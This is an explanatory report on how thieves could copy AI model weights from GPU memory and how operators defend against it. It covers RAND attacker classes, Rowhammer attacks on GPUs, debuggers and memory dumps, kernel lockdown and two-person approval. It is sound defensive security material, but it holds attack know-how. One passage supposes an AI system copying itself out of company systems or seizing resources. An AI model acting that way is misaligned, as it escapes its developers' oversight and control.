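# Theft of AI model weights from GPU memory: how the attack chain works and where it can be stopped

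## What GPU memory holds while a model runs, and who can read it

A large language model consists of an architecture, which fixes the kind and order of its calculations, and weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until those calculations give useful answers. Some developers publish their weights, but others, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run the model without paying to train it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in memory, notes that the model is the entire product for many companies, and that a competitor could serve a stolen copy or train it further at negligible extra cost.

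A thief can look for model weights in storage, in backups, on a network, or on the machine that runs the model. A company can encrypt the stored files, but the machine has to calculate with unencrypted weights. It keeps them in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs) while the model is in service, and someone with enough control of the machine may be able to copy them from that memory.

### The machine around the model

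A GPU is a processor that performs many similar calculations at once. It sits in a host, an ordinary computer with its own processor, memory and operating system. The GPU has separate memory, also called VRAM. In data-centre GPUs this is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mounted in the same package as the GPU chip. Data travels between the host and the GPU over a connection called PCIe.

Programs access GPU memory through the GPU driver, which is software in the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. The driver gives each program its own set of addresses and writes the page tables, which translate those addresses into physical locations in GPU memory. A unit on the GPU looks up the translation at every access. One program normally cannot read another's data because none of its addresses translate to the locations that hold it.

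This arrangement protects programs from each other but not from whoever controls the driver. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al., 2026), a study of GPU security, calls a party privileged on the GPU if it has the driver's powers, such as access to any part of GPU memory. An operating system administrator, or an intruder who has gained the same rights, can normally replace or instruct the driver.

In cloud data centres, a layer of software called the hypervisor runs below the operating system. It divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which looks to its user like a separate computer. The customer administers the virtual machine, and the cloud company administers the hypervisor. Without special hardware protection, the hypervisor can read the memory of the virtual machines and of the GPUs attached to them.

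### From encrypted file to readable weights

The weights begin as files in storage. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) measured the startup of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. By default, vLLM loads the weight files into host memory, then copies the values to GPU memory. Other loading methods are more direct. For example, CoreWeave's Tensorizer puts the weights into GPU memory without staging them in host memory.

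Encryption protects the first part of this path. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that encrypts each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix) with its own key. A master key encrypts those keys, and a separate key service can withhold the master key until the machine meets the owner's conditions. Someone who copies only the file cannot use the weights. When an authorised machine loads the model, the software decrypts each tensor the first time it is needed and keeps the readable version in memory to avoid decrypting it again. In tests with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, a tensor of about 300 MiB briefly took up nearly 900 MiB of host memory, which held the data as read from disk, the decrypted data, and another copy for the Python program that had requested it. Zhu and colleagues claim protection only against an attacker who has the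 file but lacks the keys, and did not design the format to protect a running model.

Host memory can also hold a copy of the weights long after loading has finished, because operating systems keep recently read files in spare memory, called the page cache, in case a program needs them again. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, an open model whose weights take up 16.38 GB. With the file already in the page cache, the serving program initialised in about 11 seconds, whether the file had come from a network drive or a local one. With the cache emptied, a full read would take roughly eight minutes from the network drive, at 34.7 MB per second, and two minutes from the local drive, at 130 MB per second, so operators have good reason not to clear the cache. Whether a thief could use the cached copy depends on the encryption. Ordinary disk encryption works below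 the cache and leaves a readable copy there. If the application itself decrypts the file, the cached copy stays encrypted.

Weights normally have to be decrypted while a model runs, because the model produces its output mostly by multiplying matrices, and a processor needs the actual values to multiply them. The known exception is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, judges it not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI services require. Zhu and colleagues cite a figure of several minutes for a single pass through a fully encrypted model of about 100 million parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model is about 80 times larger and needs one pass for roughly every word fragment it writes.

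A less radical idea is to store the weights encrypted in GPU memory and decrypt them at each use. The difficulty is how much the GPU has to read. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU reads the weights again for each token. In an example from *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a GPU running a 70-billion-parameter model reads all 140 GB of weights per token. Serving programs reduce the reading per token by handling many users' requests in the same pass, but the volume remains very large. Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting HBM would make every access prohibitively slow. This is a design argument, not a measurement, but it fits current products, which protect GPU memory by controlling access to it. Confidential computing, which later sections describe, does this by blocking the host and hypervisor from memory that the GPU itself can still read. *An Approach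 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this protection *encryption in use* and recommends it against attackers who have already broken into the servers.

The weights also stay in GPU memory, unchanged, for as long as a deployment runs, which can be weeks. The serving program copies them there once, at startup, and then only reads them. Removing them between requests would mean repeating the startup, which took 20 seconds when Kabakibo and colleagues timed a small model of 3 billion parameters on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Jain and colleagues point out that an attacker who obtains only part of the weights can therefore return later for the rest.

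### How much memory the weights take up

The size of a model's weights follows from a simple formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is a single weight, and the usual 16-bit serving format stores each one in 2 bytes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes up 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB. Qwen3-8B takes up slightly more, 16.38 GB, because it has about 8.2 billion parameters, rounded to "8B" in its name.

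Operators can shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, a technique called quantization. The same 8 billion parameters need 8 GB at one byte each and 4 GB at half a byte, plus a little extra for the scaling factors that quantized formats use. GPU memory then holds the less precise version, so a thief would get that version.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which saves computation by sending each token through only some of the model's parts. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for any one token. But the next token may need different parts, so the machine keeps all of them in memory, where they take up 93.4 GB.

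Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the largest models of 2025 have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, one trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB, far more than a single GPU can hold, so operators split such models across many GPUs.

### What else is in the memory

GPU memory also holds data that comes from the model's users. The shortest-lived of this data is the activations, the intermediate results passed from one step of the calculation to the next. *WKVQuant* (2024) explains that the program can free their memory as soon as the next step has used them, so they take up little space while the model generates its answer.

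The key-value cache, or KV cache, lasts longer. For each token of a conversation, the model computes two sets of numbers, keys and values, which it needs again for every later token. It stores them so as not to repeat the work. In Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the size of this cache for one conversation, with numbers of 2 bytes each, is:

size in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

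Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel units that each keep their own keys and values). For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number. That adds up to 131,072 bytes per token. A conversation of 4,096 tokens therefore takes 537 MB, and one of 131,072 tokens takes 17.2 GB, more than the model's weights.

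| Model | Weights | KV cache, 4K tokens | KV cache, 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16 GB | 0.54 GB | 17.2 GB |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 93.4 GB | 0.54 GB | 17.2 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 140 GB | 1.3 GB | 42.9 GB |
| GPT-3 | 350 GB | 19.3 GB | 618 GB |

Patel and Singh calculated these figures for a single conversation. For some models, the last column only illustrates the growth, since GPT-3 could not take in a text that long. The weights stay the same size however many people use the model, while the cache grows with the number and length of their conversations, as *RAP* (2025) also explains. At startup, vLLM measures how much memory the model needs and gives the rest to the cache. A copy of the whole GPU memory therefore contains a good deal besides the weights.

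For users, the KV cache is the sensitive part. It holds numbers computed from their prompts and the model's answers, not the text itself, but the model can continue a conversation from those numbers, so they carry much of what the text said. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how serving programs reserve one large region of GPU memory, divide it into blocks and reuse the blocks for successive requests. When a request ends, the program may keep its blocks in case a later prompt begins with the same words, and it can move them to host memory if GPU memory runs short. Programs do not always wipe a block before reusing it. In one vLLM bug, a block that should have received new data kept its old contents. The paper collects 29 past bugs in how vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, handle these blocks, and reports 8 new ones. The consequences ranged from garbled answers to requests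 reading each other's data. A memory capture could expose the prompts in progress and some that users had sent earlier.

Training fills the memory differently. The program takes a batch of examples from the training data, runs the model on it and measures the error. For each weight, it computes a gradient, a number that indicates how a small change to that weight would alter the error. It uses the gradients to adjust the weights and moves on to the next batch. At any moment the GPUs hold the weights, the gradients, running averages used to calculate the adjustments, and the current batch with its activations.

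The rest of the training data is in storage. A capture during training therefore exposes only the batch being processed, and perhaps a few more that the host has fetched in advance. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so if a batch held 15 million, one capture would contain about a millionth of the data. An attacker would have to keep capturing until training ended to collect the whole set, and anyone with that much access would do better to look for the stored files. A machine that only serves a finished model holds no training batches, although a thief may be able to use the weights to recover passages that the model has memorised.

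Jain and colleagues regard model weights as more exposed during serving than during training. During training, the weights change constantly and stay on a few closely managed clusters. Finished weights do not change, and companies copy them to many machines, often in data centres that belong to someone else.

### Who is in a position to read it

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to running protected models on the company's GPUs, lists the kinds of privileged access that could expose a model: host, hypervisor, storage, network, data centre and support. Storage and network staff handle the weights as files, and they see nothing useful if the owner has encrypted them properly. Reading the weights in GPU memory requires one of five positions on or beneath the running machine.

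The first kind of access belongs to the administrator, an employee or contractor with full rights on the machine, who controls the operating system and therefore the GPU driver. If the weight files are unencrypted on disk, an administrator could copy them from there, so GPU memory matters most when the owner has encrypted the files and restricted access to the keys.

An outsider who compromises the host gains the same powers, because whoever controls the operating system also controls the GPU driver.

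Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish a model's owner from the service provider whose machines run it, which is often a different company. According to NVIDIA, the operator of a cloud platform controls the physical host, its firmware (the built-in software that starts the hardware), the launching of virtual machines, and the network and storage around them. Even staff who cannot log in to a customer's virtual machine may be able to duplicate or reconfigure it through the provider's management systems. How much access staff have varies. Amazon designed its Nitro servers to keep its own operators out entirely, and an outside firm reviewed the design, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that customers generally find such promises hard to check.

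A co-tenant, another customer whose programs run on the same machine or GPU, starts with no such control. The driver and the hypervisor block access, so a co-tenant has to find a flaw in them or in the hardware. Lin and colleagues showed that this is possible by getting an ordinary GPU program to read other programs' memory, including model weights, on one type of workstation GPU with its error correction switched off.

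Someone with physical access to the server can try to bypass the software, for instance by attaching equipment to the connection between the host and the GPU. That requires special hardware and time alone with the machine.

The attack chain in the following sections starts mainly from the administrator, the compromised host or the cloud operator. Anyone with this access needs no flaw in the GPU, because the machine's normal design already gives them control over its memory. Software running on the same machine can do little to stop them. Jain and colleagues designed their scrambling method to protect against co-tenants, foreign GPUs on the same network and people with physical access, and they state that an attacker who fully controls the host's operating system or hypervisor can defeat any defence of this kind.

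## How attackers could gain privileged access to the machine

Administrators and cloud operators already control the machine as part of their job, but anyone else has to gain that control. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, introduced much of the vocabulary for discussing how. It sets out what it would take to protect a leading model from different kinds of thief. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 attack vectors, which are distinct techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights.

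### RAND's classes of attacker and security levels

RAND groups the 38 attack vectors into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials such as passwords, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. Another covers attacks specific to AI systems. The rest cover wiretaps and other unusual access to data or networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Attackers have already used the great majority of these vectors against real targets, though RAND included a few based only on expert opinion.

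RAND also ranks attackers in five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection needed to stop attackers in that class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework from weights to research secrets and kept the same five classes.

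| Class | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have fewer resources but more access | SL3 |
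| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Each level includes every measure from the levels below it. Higher levels also require more independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, without guaranteeing protection. For example, it says an SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations" by OC4 attackers. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but were divided about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

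### Which attackers could reach a serving host

RAND's experts rated how feasible each vector is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The ratings assume an average technology company with SL1 protection, so they do not apply directly to a developer with better defences. They also cover only a single operation, and repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If each operation had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

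To reach a serving host, an amateur would need someone to make a mistake, such as leaving a password in public code. When rating the theft of research techniques, the experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and social engineering (tricking people into giving access) feasible even for amateurs (OC1). A thief might find those techniques in a chat message or on a laptop. Weights in GPU memory normally sit behind more barriers, so an amateur's chances of stealing them are probably lower.

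OC3 is the least capable class of attacker with a realistic route to a well-run host. An insider may already have a login that reaches the machine, and a criminal group can spend months trying to get one. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for an organisation at that level. State groups can use the same routes and others. The experts rated eight vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND suspects its ratings understate the threat from states, because many national security experts it interviewed said most major state operations they knew of had never become public.

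RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024. It did not think that standard products and practices could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A company can keep its stored weights on a network with no outside connection, but a serving host has to receive customers' requests. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that divide their systems into strict partitions and pass data between them through one-way links. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and software that they cannot freely change.

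Companies do not publish their security levels (SLs), so the available assessments are outsiders' estimates. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on SL5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts leading developers at roughly SL3, with some SL4 measures, such as Anthropic's use of binary allowlisting, which lets a machine run only approved programs. If these estimates are right, the leading developers can expect to stop most criminals and insiders, but not the intelligence service of a major state.

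### Insiders and stolen credentials

RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Insiders may act for money, out of resentment or under threat, and a foreign intelligence service can also get its own candidate hired. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. The weights of a large model are far more data than 500 documents, but an employee with administrator rights on a serving host already has the privileged access that other attackers would first have to gain.

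Multiparty authorisation is the most direct defence against an insider acting alone. This rule, which RAND introduces at SL3, prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive action without another person's approval, so a thief has to enlist or deceive a colleague. SL3 also requires an insider threat programme, which watches for warning signs among staff, and a reduction in the number of people with access to the weights. The experts disagreed sharply about how far to reduce it. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

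RAND proposes easing the conflict by giving most staff a restricted interface, a small, closely reviewed program that lets researchers run or adjust the model but has no function for copying the weights. This works for people who use the model, but not for the machine's administrator, who can bypass the interface through the operating system. For administrators, operators rely on logging and on separating roles, which the next section describes.

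Thiergart argues that developers should also treat their own AI systems as a new kind of insider threat, because a model with access to company systems might try to copy itself out of them or take control of resources. She expects such systems to pose threats that security teams have never dealt with. A developer can limit an AI agent's permissions as it would an employee's, and deny the agent administrator rights on the hosts that hold the weights.

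An outsider who steals an employee's credentials can log in with that employee's access. The thief may trick the employee into typing a password on a fake login page, guess a weak password, or find one that somebody left exposed. From an ordinary account, the thief can then look for ways to gain higher privileges. At SL2, RAND requires hardware security keys for sensitive actions. These small devices take part in the login and respond only to the genuine site, so a fake page collects nothing the thief can use to log in to the real one.

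A security key does not help if the thief already controls the employee's computer and waits for the employee to log in. The multiparty rule still helps, because the thief has one person's rights but not the second person's approval. For this reason, RAND treats measures against insiders as protection against impostors too.

### Flaws in software

An intruder can sometimes exploit a flaw in a program to make it run their instructions. Many attacks use flaws that the supplier has already fixed but the victim has not yet patched. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager company, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The fix had been available for more than two years. Prompt updates close this route, and RAND calls for more frequent updates at each security level from SL1 to SL3.

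Updates cannot fix a zero-day, a flaw that the software's supplier does not yet know about. Skilled groups find zero-days themselves, and a state can keep a stock of them. Even heavily examined software contains serious flaws. Suppliers and researchers reported 21 high-severity ones in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, in the nine years for which RAND had severity ratings. Defenders therefore have to assume that some part of the system will fail. The main response at SL3 is to reduce the attack surface, meaning all the software and connections that an intruder could try to exploit. A serving host needs a GPU driver, a serving program and a way to receive requests, so its operator can remove programs such as email clients and web browsers.

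The serving program needs particular care because it handles text from strangers. RAND lists flaws in machine-learning software as a separate attack vector, along with prompts that cause a system to run code. An intruder who takes over a normal program gets only that program's rights and usually needs a second flaw to reach the kernel. But the serving program keeps the weights in its own GPU memory, so an intruder who takes it over may be able to read them without further rights. Limiting the serving program's permissions protects the rest of the machine but does not stop the program itself from reading the weights.

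### Suppliers and cloud operators

Attackers can get in through a company's suppliers and contractors even if the company secures its own staff and software. A serving host runs code from many open-source projects on hardware that other companies built, and contractors may have access to it. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks through software suppliers as highly feasible for every class of attacker. They rated attacks through hardware as much harder for OC1 and OC2, who lack the necessary factory contacts or physical access.

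Controls on suppliers start with a review of who they are and how they protect themselves. At SL3, RAND asks for an inventory of all software and asks that suppliers be as secure as the company they serve. SL4 adds Level 3 of SLSA, a standard for how software is built. Level 3 requires a protected build system that produces a signed record of where each program came from, so a company can detect a version from an unexpected source.

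A company's limits on who may use a model are only as strong as the controls of the contractors it gives access to. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched a limited release of its Mythos Preview model, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through access the company had given to a contractor. The account concerns use of the model and does not mention theft of its weights, which would require deeper access.

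When a cloud operator runs the machine, the customer's controls stop at the edge of the virtual machine. The customer can require two approvals from its own staff, but cannot impose that rule on the people who run the hypervisor. RAND recommends confidential computing at SL4 to address this. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology is valuable, but RAND considered it too immature for production use in mid-2024. A later section describes its progress since then.

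RAND's analysis mostly assumes that state attackers are foreign intelligence services working in secret. It warns that a company will find it significantly harder to protect its weights in a country whose own intelligence services use state power for operations at home.

### From ordinary GPU use to privileged access

The University of Toronto study *GPUBreach*, in which an ordinary GPU program read other programs' memory, relied on a physical weakness of memory chips called Rowhammer. These chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and repeatedly accessing one row of cells can disturb neighbouring rows until a bit changes. Researchers had known of this effect in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) first produced it on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. They changed only eight bits, which was enough to reduce the accuracy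 of AI models by up to 80%.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues used this kind of damage on the same type of card to change any part of the GPU's memory as well as read it. They obtained model weights, as well as secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library, and then took administrator control of the host. The host takeover matters even on a machine with only one customer, because any program allowed to use the GPU could give an attacker control of the whole system.

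Several conditions limit what this means for model theft. The attacker must be able to run their own program on the GPU, which someone who only sends prompts to a model cannot do. The A6000 is a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and its error correction was off. The largest models run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, and nobody had shown such an attack on those when the paper appeared. The researchers also did not cover the main methods cloud companies use to divide data-centre GPUs among customers. Leaked weights may reveal which family a model belongs to, through the fingerprints described later, but a thief still has to reconstruct the rest to get a working model.

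Two other groups published similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in 2026. They differ from *GPUBreach* mainly in whether they work with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that restricts which parts of host memory a device such as a GPU can reach. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), both attacks need it to be off, which is the default in many machines' firmware settings, while *GPUBreach* works with it on. This difference matters less for stealing weights than it seems, because the IOMMU protects host memory and the weights are in GPU memory.

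The numbers of changed bits also vary widely:

| Attack | Bit changes per GB on an RTX A6000, error correction off | Result | Worked with error correction on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Less accurate models | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Access to host memory, IOMMU off | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host, IOMMU on | Yes |

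These figures come from *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which collects them from the separate papers. PT Security's *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs* (2026) gives a much higher count for GeForge, up to 1,171 changes, but that was the total on a different card, the RTX 3060. The Toronto researchers dispute GeForge's explanation of its technique, arguing that it probably worked much like the earlier ones. Neither the higher count nor the dispute contradicts the central result. Three groups separately found that on some GPUs, a program with ordinary rights can break out of its own memory.

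### Error correction and its limits

Error-correcting code (ECC) is the standard defence against damaged bits. The GPU stores check bits with the data and uses them to find and repair errors. Earlier analysis suggests that the A6000 stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to repair one changed bit in the group, or to detect but not repair two. If three or more bits in the group change, the GPU may "repair" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error.

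ECC takes up 6.25% of the GPU's memory, or about 3 GB on a 48 GB card. It can also slow the GPU by up to 10%, according to *GPUBreach*. Some operators prefer to avoid these losses, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction (ECC) after *GPUHammer*, and for about a year this was good advice because ECC stopped the first four attacks. When the Toronto group reported *GPUBreach* to NVIDIA in November 2025, the company replied that it might update its existing security notice. Slashdot's *NVIDIA Warns Its High-End GPUs May Be Vulnerable to Rowhammer Attacks* explains that some newer memory chips also have built-in error correction, which users cannot turn off. This offers some protection, although researchers have already flipped bits in ordinary computer memory with the same feature.

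*GPUThor*, which became public in August 2026, showed that ECC alone is no longer enough. It produced far more bit changes than the earlier attacks, about 7,000 times as many as *GPUHammer* on the same A6000. The paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times more compares two different cards. At that rate, some errors fall close enough together to defeat ECC. In samples from four card types with ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 cases of two changed bits in one 16-byte group and two cases of three. They then turned ECC on in the A6000 and still gained privileged access. Detecting a double error did not always prevent this, because the GPU takes a moment to stop after it finds one.

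NVIDIA responded with new guidance, which OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, passed on to its members. It includes advice to configure the IOMMU properly. This is sensible for protecting the host, but the Toronto group assumed an active IOMMU in both *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor*. NVIDIA also says that the same access patterns caused no bit changes on cards with HBM2e or GDDR6X memory, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. This is reassuring for data centres but not conclusive, because the researchers developed those patterns for GDDR6, and other patterns might work on other memory.

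The more dependable control is to keep strangers' programs off any GPU that holds valuable weights. If a developer rents whole machines and runs only its own software on them, there is no co-tenant to launch an attack. ECC is still worth using as a second layer despite its drawbacks, partly because it makes an attack easier to notice. With ECC on, *GPUThor* caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each one made the card unusable until a reset. The GPU also counts the errors it corrects, so an operator who monitors both corrected and uncorrectable errors has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong. After nine uncorrectable errors in one bank of memory, or 512 across the card, the GPU reports that it is due for replacement.

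## Debuggers and memory dumps: who may use them, and how operators restrict and detect them

Someone with administrator rights on a serving host can read the model with ordinary engineering tools. A debugger lets an engineer pause a running program, look at the values in its memory and resume it, which helps when the program hangs or gives wrong answers. A memory dump is a copy of memory's raw contents at one moment. Operating systems can write one automatically when a program crashes, so engineers can work out the cause. Incident responders, who investigate break-ins, also take memory dumps, because some malicious software runs only in memory and disappears when the machine is switched off.

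These tools expose weights because they copy or display memory regardless of what it holds. An engineer tracing a wrong answer may need to see the numbers in one matrix, but the tool that shows it can also show every other matrix. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings gives users full access to the weights, and so fails the SL3 rules. Ordinary debuggers work on host memory, but GPU makers also supply debuggers that can show GPU memory.

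A dump of host memory can contain weights from the page cache, or the keys that decrypt the weight files. If the operating system writes that dump to disk after a crash, a readable copy of the weights or keys may end up beside the encrypted files. Operators therefore have to turn off automatic dumps on serving hosts or protect them as strictly as the weights. Dumps that their own investigators take need the same protection.

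### What the operating system checks

An operating system does not let every program inspect every other. On Linux, which most AI servers run, the kernel makes a series of checks, which the manual page *ptrace(2)* sets out:

1. A program may always inspect itself.
2. To inspect another program, it must run under the same user and group accounts.
3. The other program must not have closed itself to inspection, as some programs that handle passwords or keys do.
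4. The kernel's security modules must agree. The standard one refuses if the other program has privileges that the inspecting program lacks.

The privilege to inspect other users' programs overrides the second and third checks and satisfies the standard module in the fourth. Administrators need to diagnose faults in programs they did not start, so their programs normally have this privilege, and the checks do not restrict them as they do other users.

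They also give little protection between programs that run under one account. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page, an attacker who takes over a chat program could use the debugging functions to extract passwords or keys from the same user's web browser. Yama is an optional security module that narrows this access. It offers four levels of restriction:

| Level | What an ordinary program may debug | What an administrator may debug |
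|---|---|---|
| No extra restriction | Programs under the same account | Any program |
| Restricted (the default) | Programs that it started, or that name it as their debugger | Any program |
| Administrators only | None | Any program |
| Complete | None | None |

Only the complete level restricts administrators, and nobody can relax it while the machine is running. Yama's two middle levels can give less protection when a program isolates itself from the rest of the machine with user namespaces, a Linux feature that some containers also use. According to *ptrace(2)*, this is because the account that creates a namespace has full privileges over the programs inside it.

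The kernel enforces even the complete level, so it holds only while the kernel is intact. The same is true of file permissions and user accounts. File encryption does not depend on the kernel in this way, but its protection ends when an authorised machine decrypts the weights to use them. Neither encryption nor access rules can stop an attacker who fully controls a running host. Defenders can still make full control harder to gain, take some powers away from the administrator, and arrange for someone else to notice an attack.

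### Production systems without debugging functions

The simplest measure is to leave debuggers off the serving host, turn off crash dumps and set the complete restriction on inspecting running programs. The Linux kernel documentation argues that system builders should be able to disable the debugging functions because few people other than developers and administrators use them. With these functions disabled, neither an intruder who takes over a minor program on the host nor an employee with a limited login can use them to reach the serving program.

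An administrator could reinstall a debugger, so operators also use an allowlist of approved programs. RAND also recommends keeping a "gold image", a read-only reference copy of all the software that protects the weights, and frequently comparing the software in use with it. A difference may indicate a break-in or an honest mistake, and both need correcting. These measures do not help if the attacker has taken over the serving program itself, which can read the weights without a debugger.

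These restrictions slow repairs. Engineers can reproduce many faults on a separate machine with random numbers in place of the weights, because crashes often depend on the size and layout of the matrices rather than their values. For work that needs the real weights, one option in RAND's SL3 benchmark is an isolated computer or network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Engineers can use any tool there. Faults that appear only under live traffic are harder to debug, and staff may be tempted to make an exception for them. At SL5, RAND forbids anyone from connecting an outside device to the isolated network to debug a critical fault, even if the service is down.

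### Signed drivers and kernel modules

A kernel module is software that an administrator can add to a running kernel. The GPU driver is usually one. Because a module runs with the kernel's privileges, a malicious one could bypass every check described above. A signature requirement prevents this by making the kernel reject any module without a valid digital signature from a trusted party.

Linux includes this rule in a wider feature called lockdown. According to the manual page *kernel_lockdown(7)*, lockdown also blocks direct access to the kernel's memory and stops programs from controlling hardware in ways that could expose or change the kernel. For instance, programs may not address PCIe devices directly, which prevents them from bypassing the GPU driver this way. Lockdown turns on automatically when a machine starts in Secure Boot mode, in which the firmware accepts only signed startup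 software. Linux Magazine's *Securing the Linux kernel with lockdown mode* distinguishes an integrity mode, which keeps the administrator from modifying the running kernel, from a confidentiality mode, which also protects data in memory. An administrator cannot turn lockdown off while the machine is running.

The lockdown restrictions listed in the manual cover the kernel and the hardware, but not one program inspecting another, so lockdown alone does not stop an administrator from debugging the serving program. The complete Yama restriction does stop this, and lockdown protects the kernel that enforces it, so an operator who wants to limit administrators needs both.

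A valid signature shows who approved a driver, but a signed driver can still contain a flaw. *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor*, the memory attacks described earlier, did not need an unsigned driver. RAND similarly notes that SLSA, the standard for software builds, does not rule out malicious code from the supplier. RAND wants independent audits of the code in all hardware at SL4, and in 2024 it named GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap.

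An administrator may also be able to restart the machine with different software, and a virtual machine's kernel cannot restrict whoever runs the hypervisor beneath it. Closing these gaps requires attestation, in which the hardware proves to an outside party what software is running.

### Separate administrator roles

On many systems, one administrator can do everything. Separating the roles prevents the person who maintains the serving host from also releasing the decryption keys, approving their own access, changing the serving software or deleting the logs. A thief who steals one administrator's credentials then gets only part of what the theft requires. Even at SL1, RAND asks for a small number of predefined roles, each with the fewest privileges its work needs.

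RAND's SL3 benchmark also limits how many people may hold the most dangerous permissions. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits the output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may copy them. Nobody keeps access permanently. The numbers are based on expert judgement.

Separation of roles is weakest at the host. Once another role has released the keys and the model is running, the host's administrator doesn't need them, because the readable weights are already in memory. Separation therefore works best when the administrator has to take a machine out of service, which removes the weights, before logging in.

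### Two-person approval

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a working version of RAND's multiparty rule. An employee who needs access to model weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person has to approve the request in real time. The access expires automatically after a limited time. Because few people have access at once, the security team has less activity to watch.

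The rule has to cover every route to the weights. RAND gives examples of gaps to look for, such as a function that forces a change through without approval, or files that someone can open without using the approved tool. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its continuing work, so its coverage was incomplete at that time.

RAND also worries about an attacker who controls several employees' computers and uses one to approve a request from another. At SL4, it requires at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to the code that guards the weights, so that other staff have a chance to see the proposal. This delay suits planned changes but is hard to apply to emergency repairs, when an administrator needs access within minutes.

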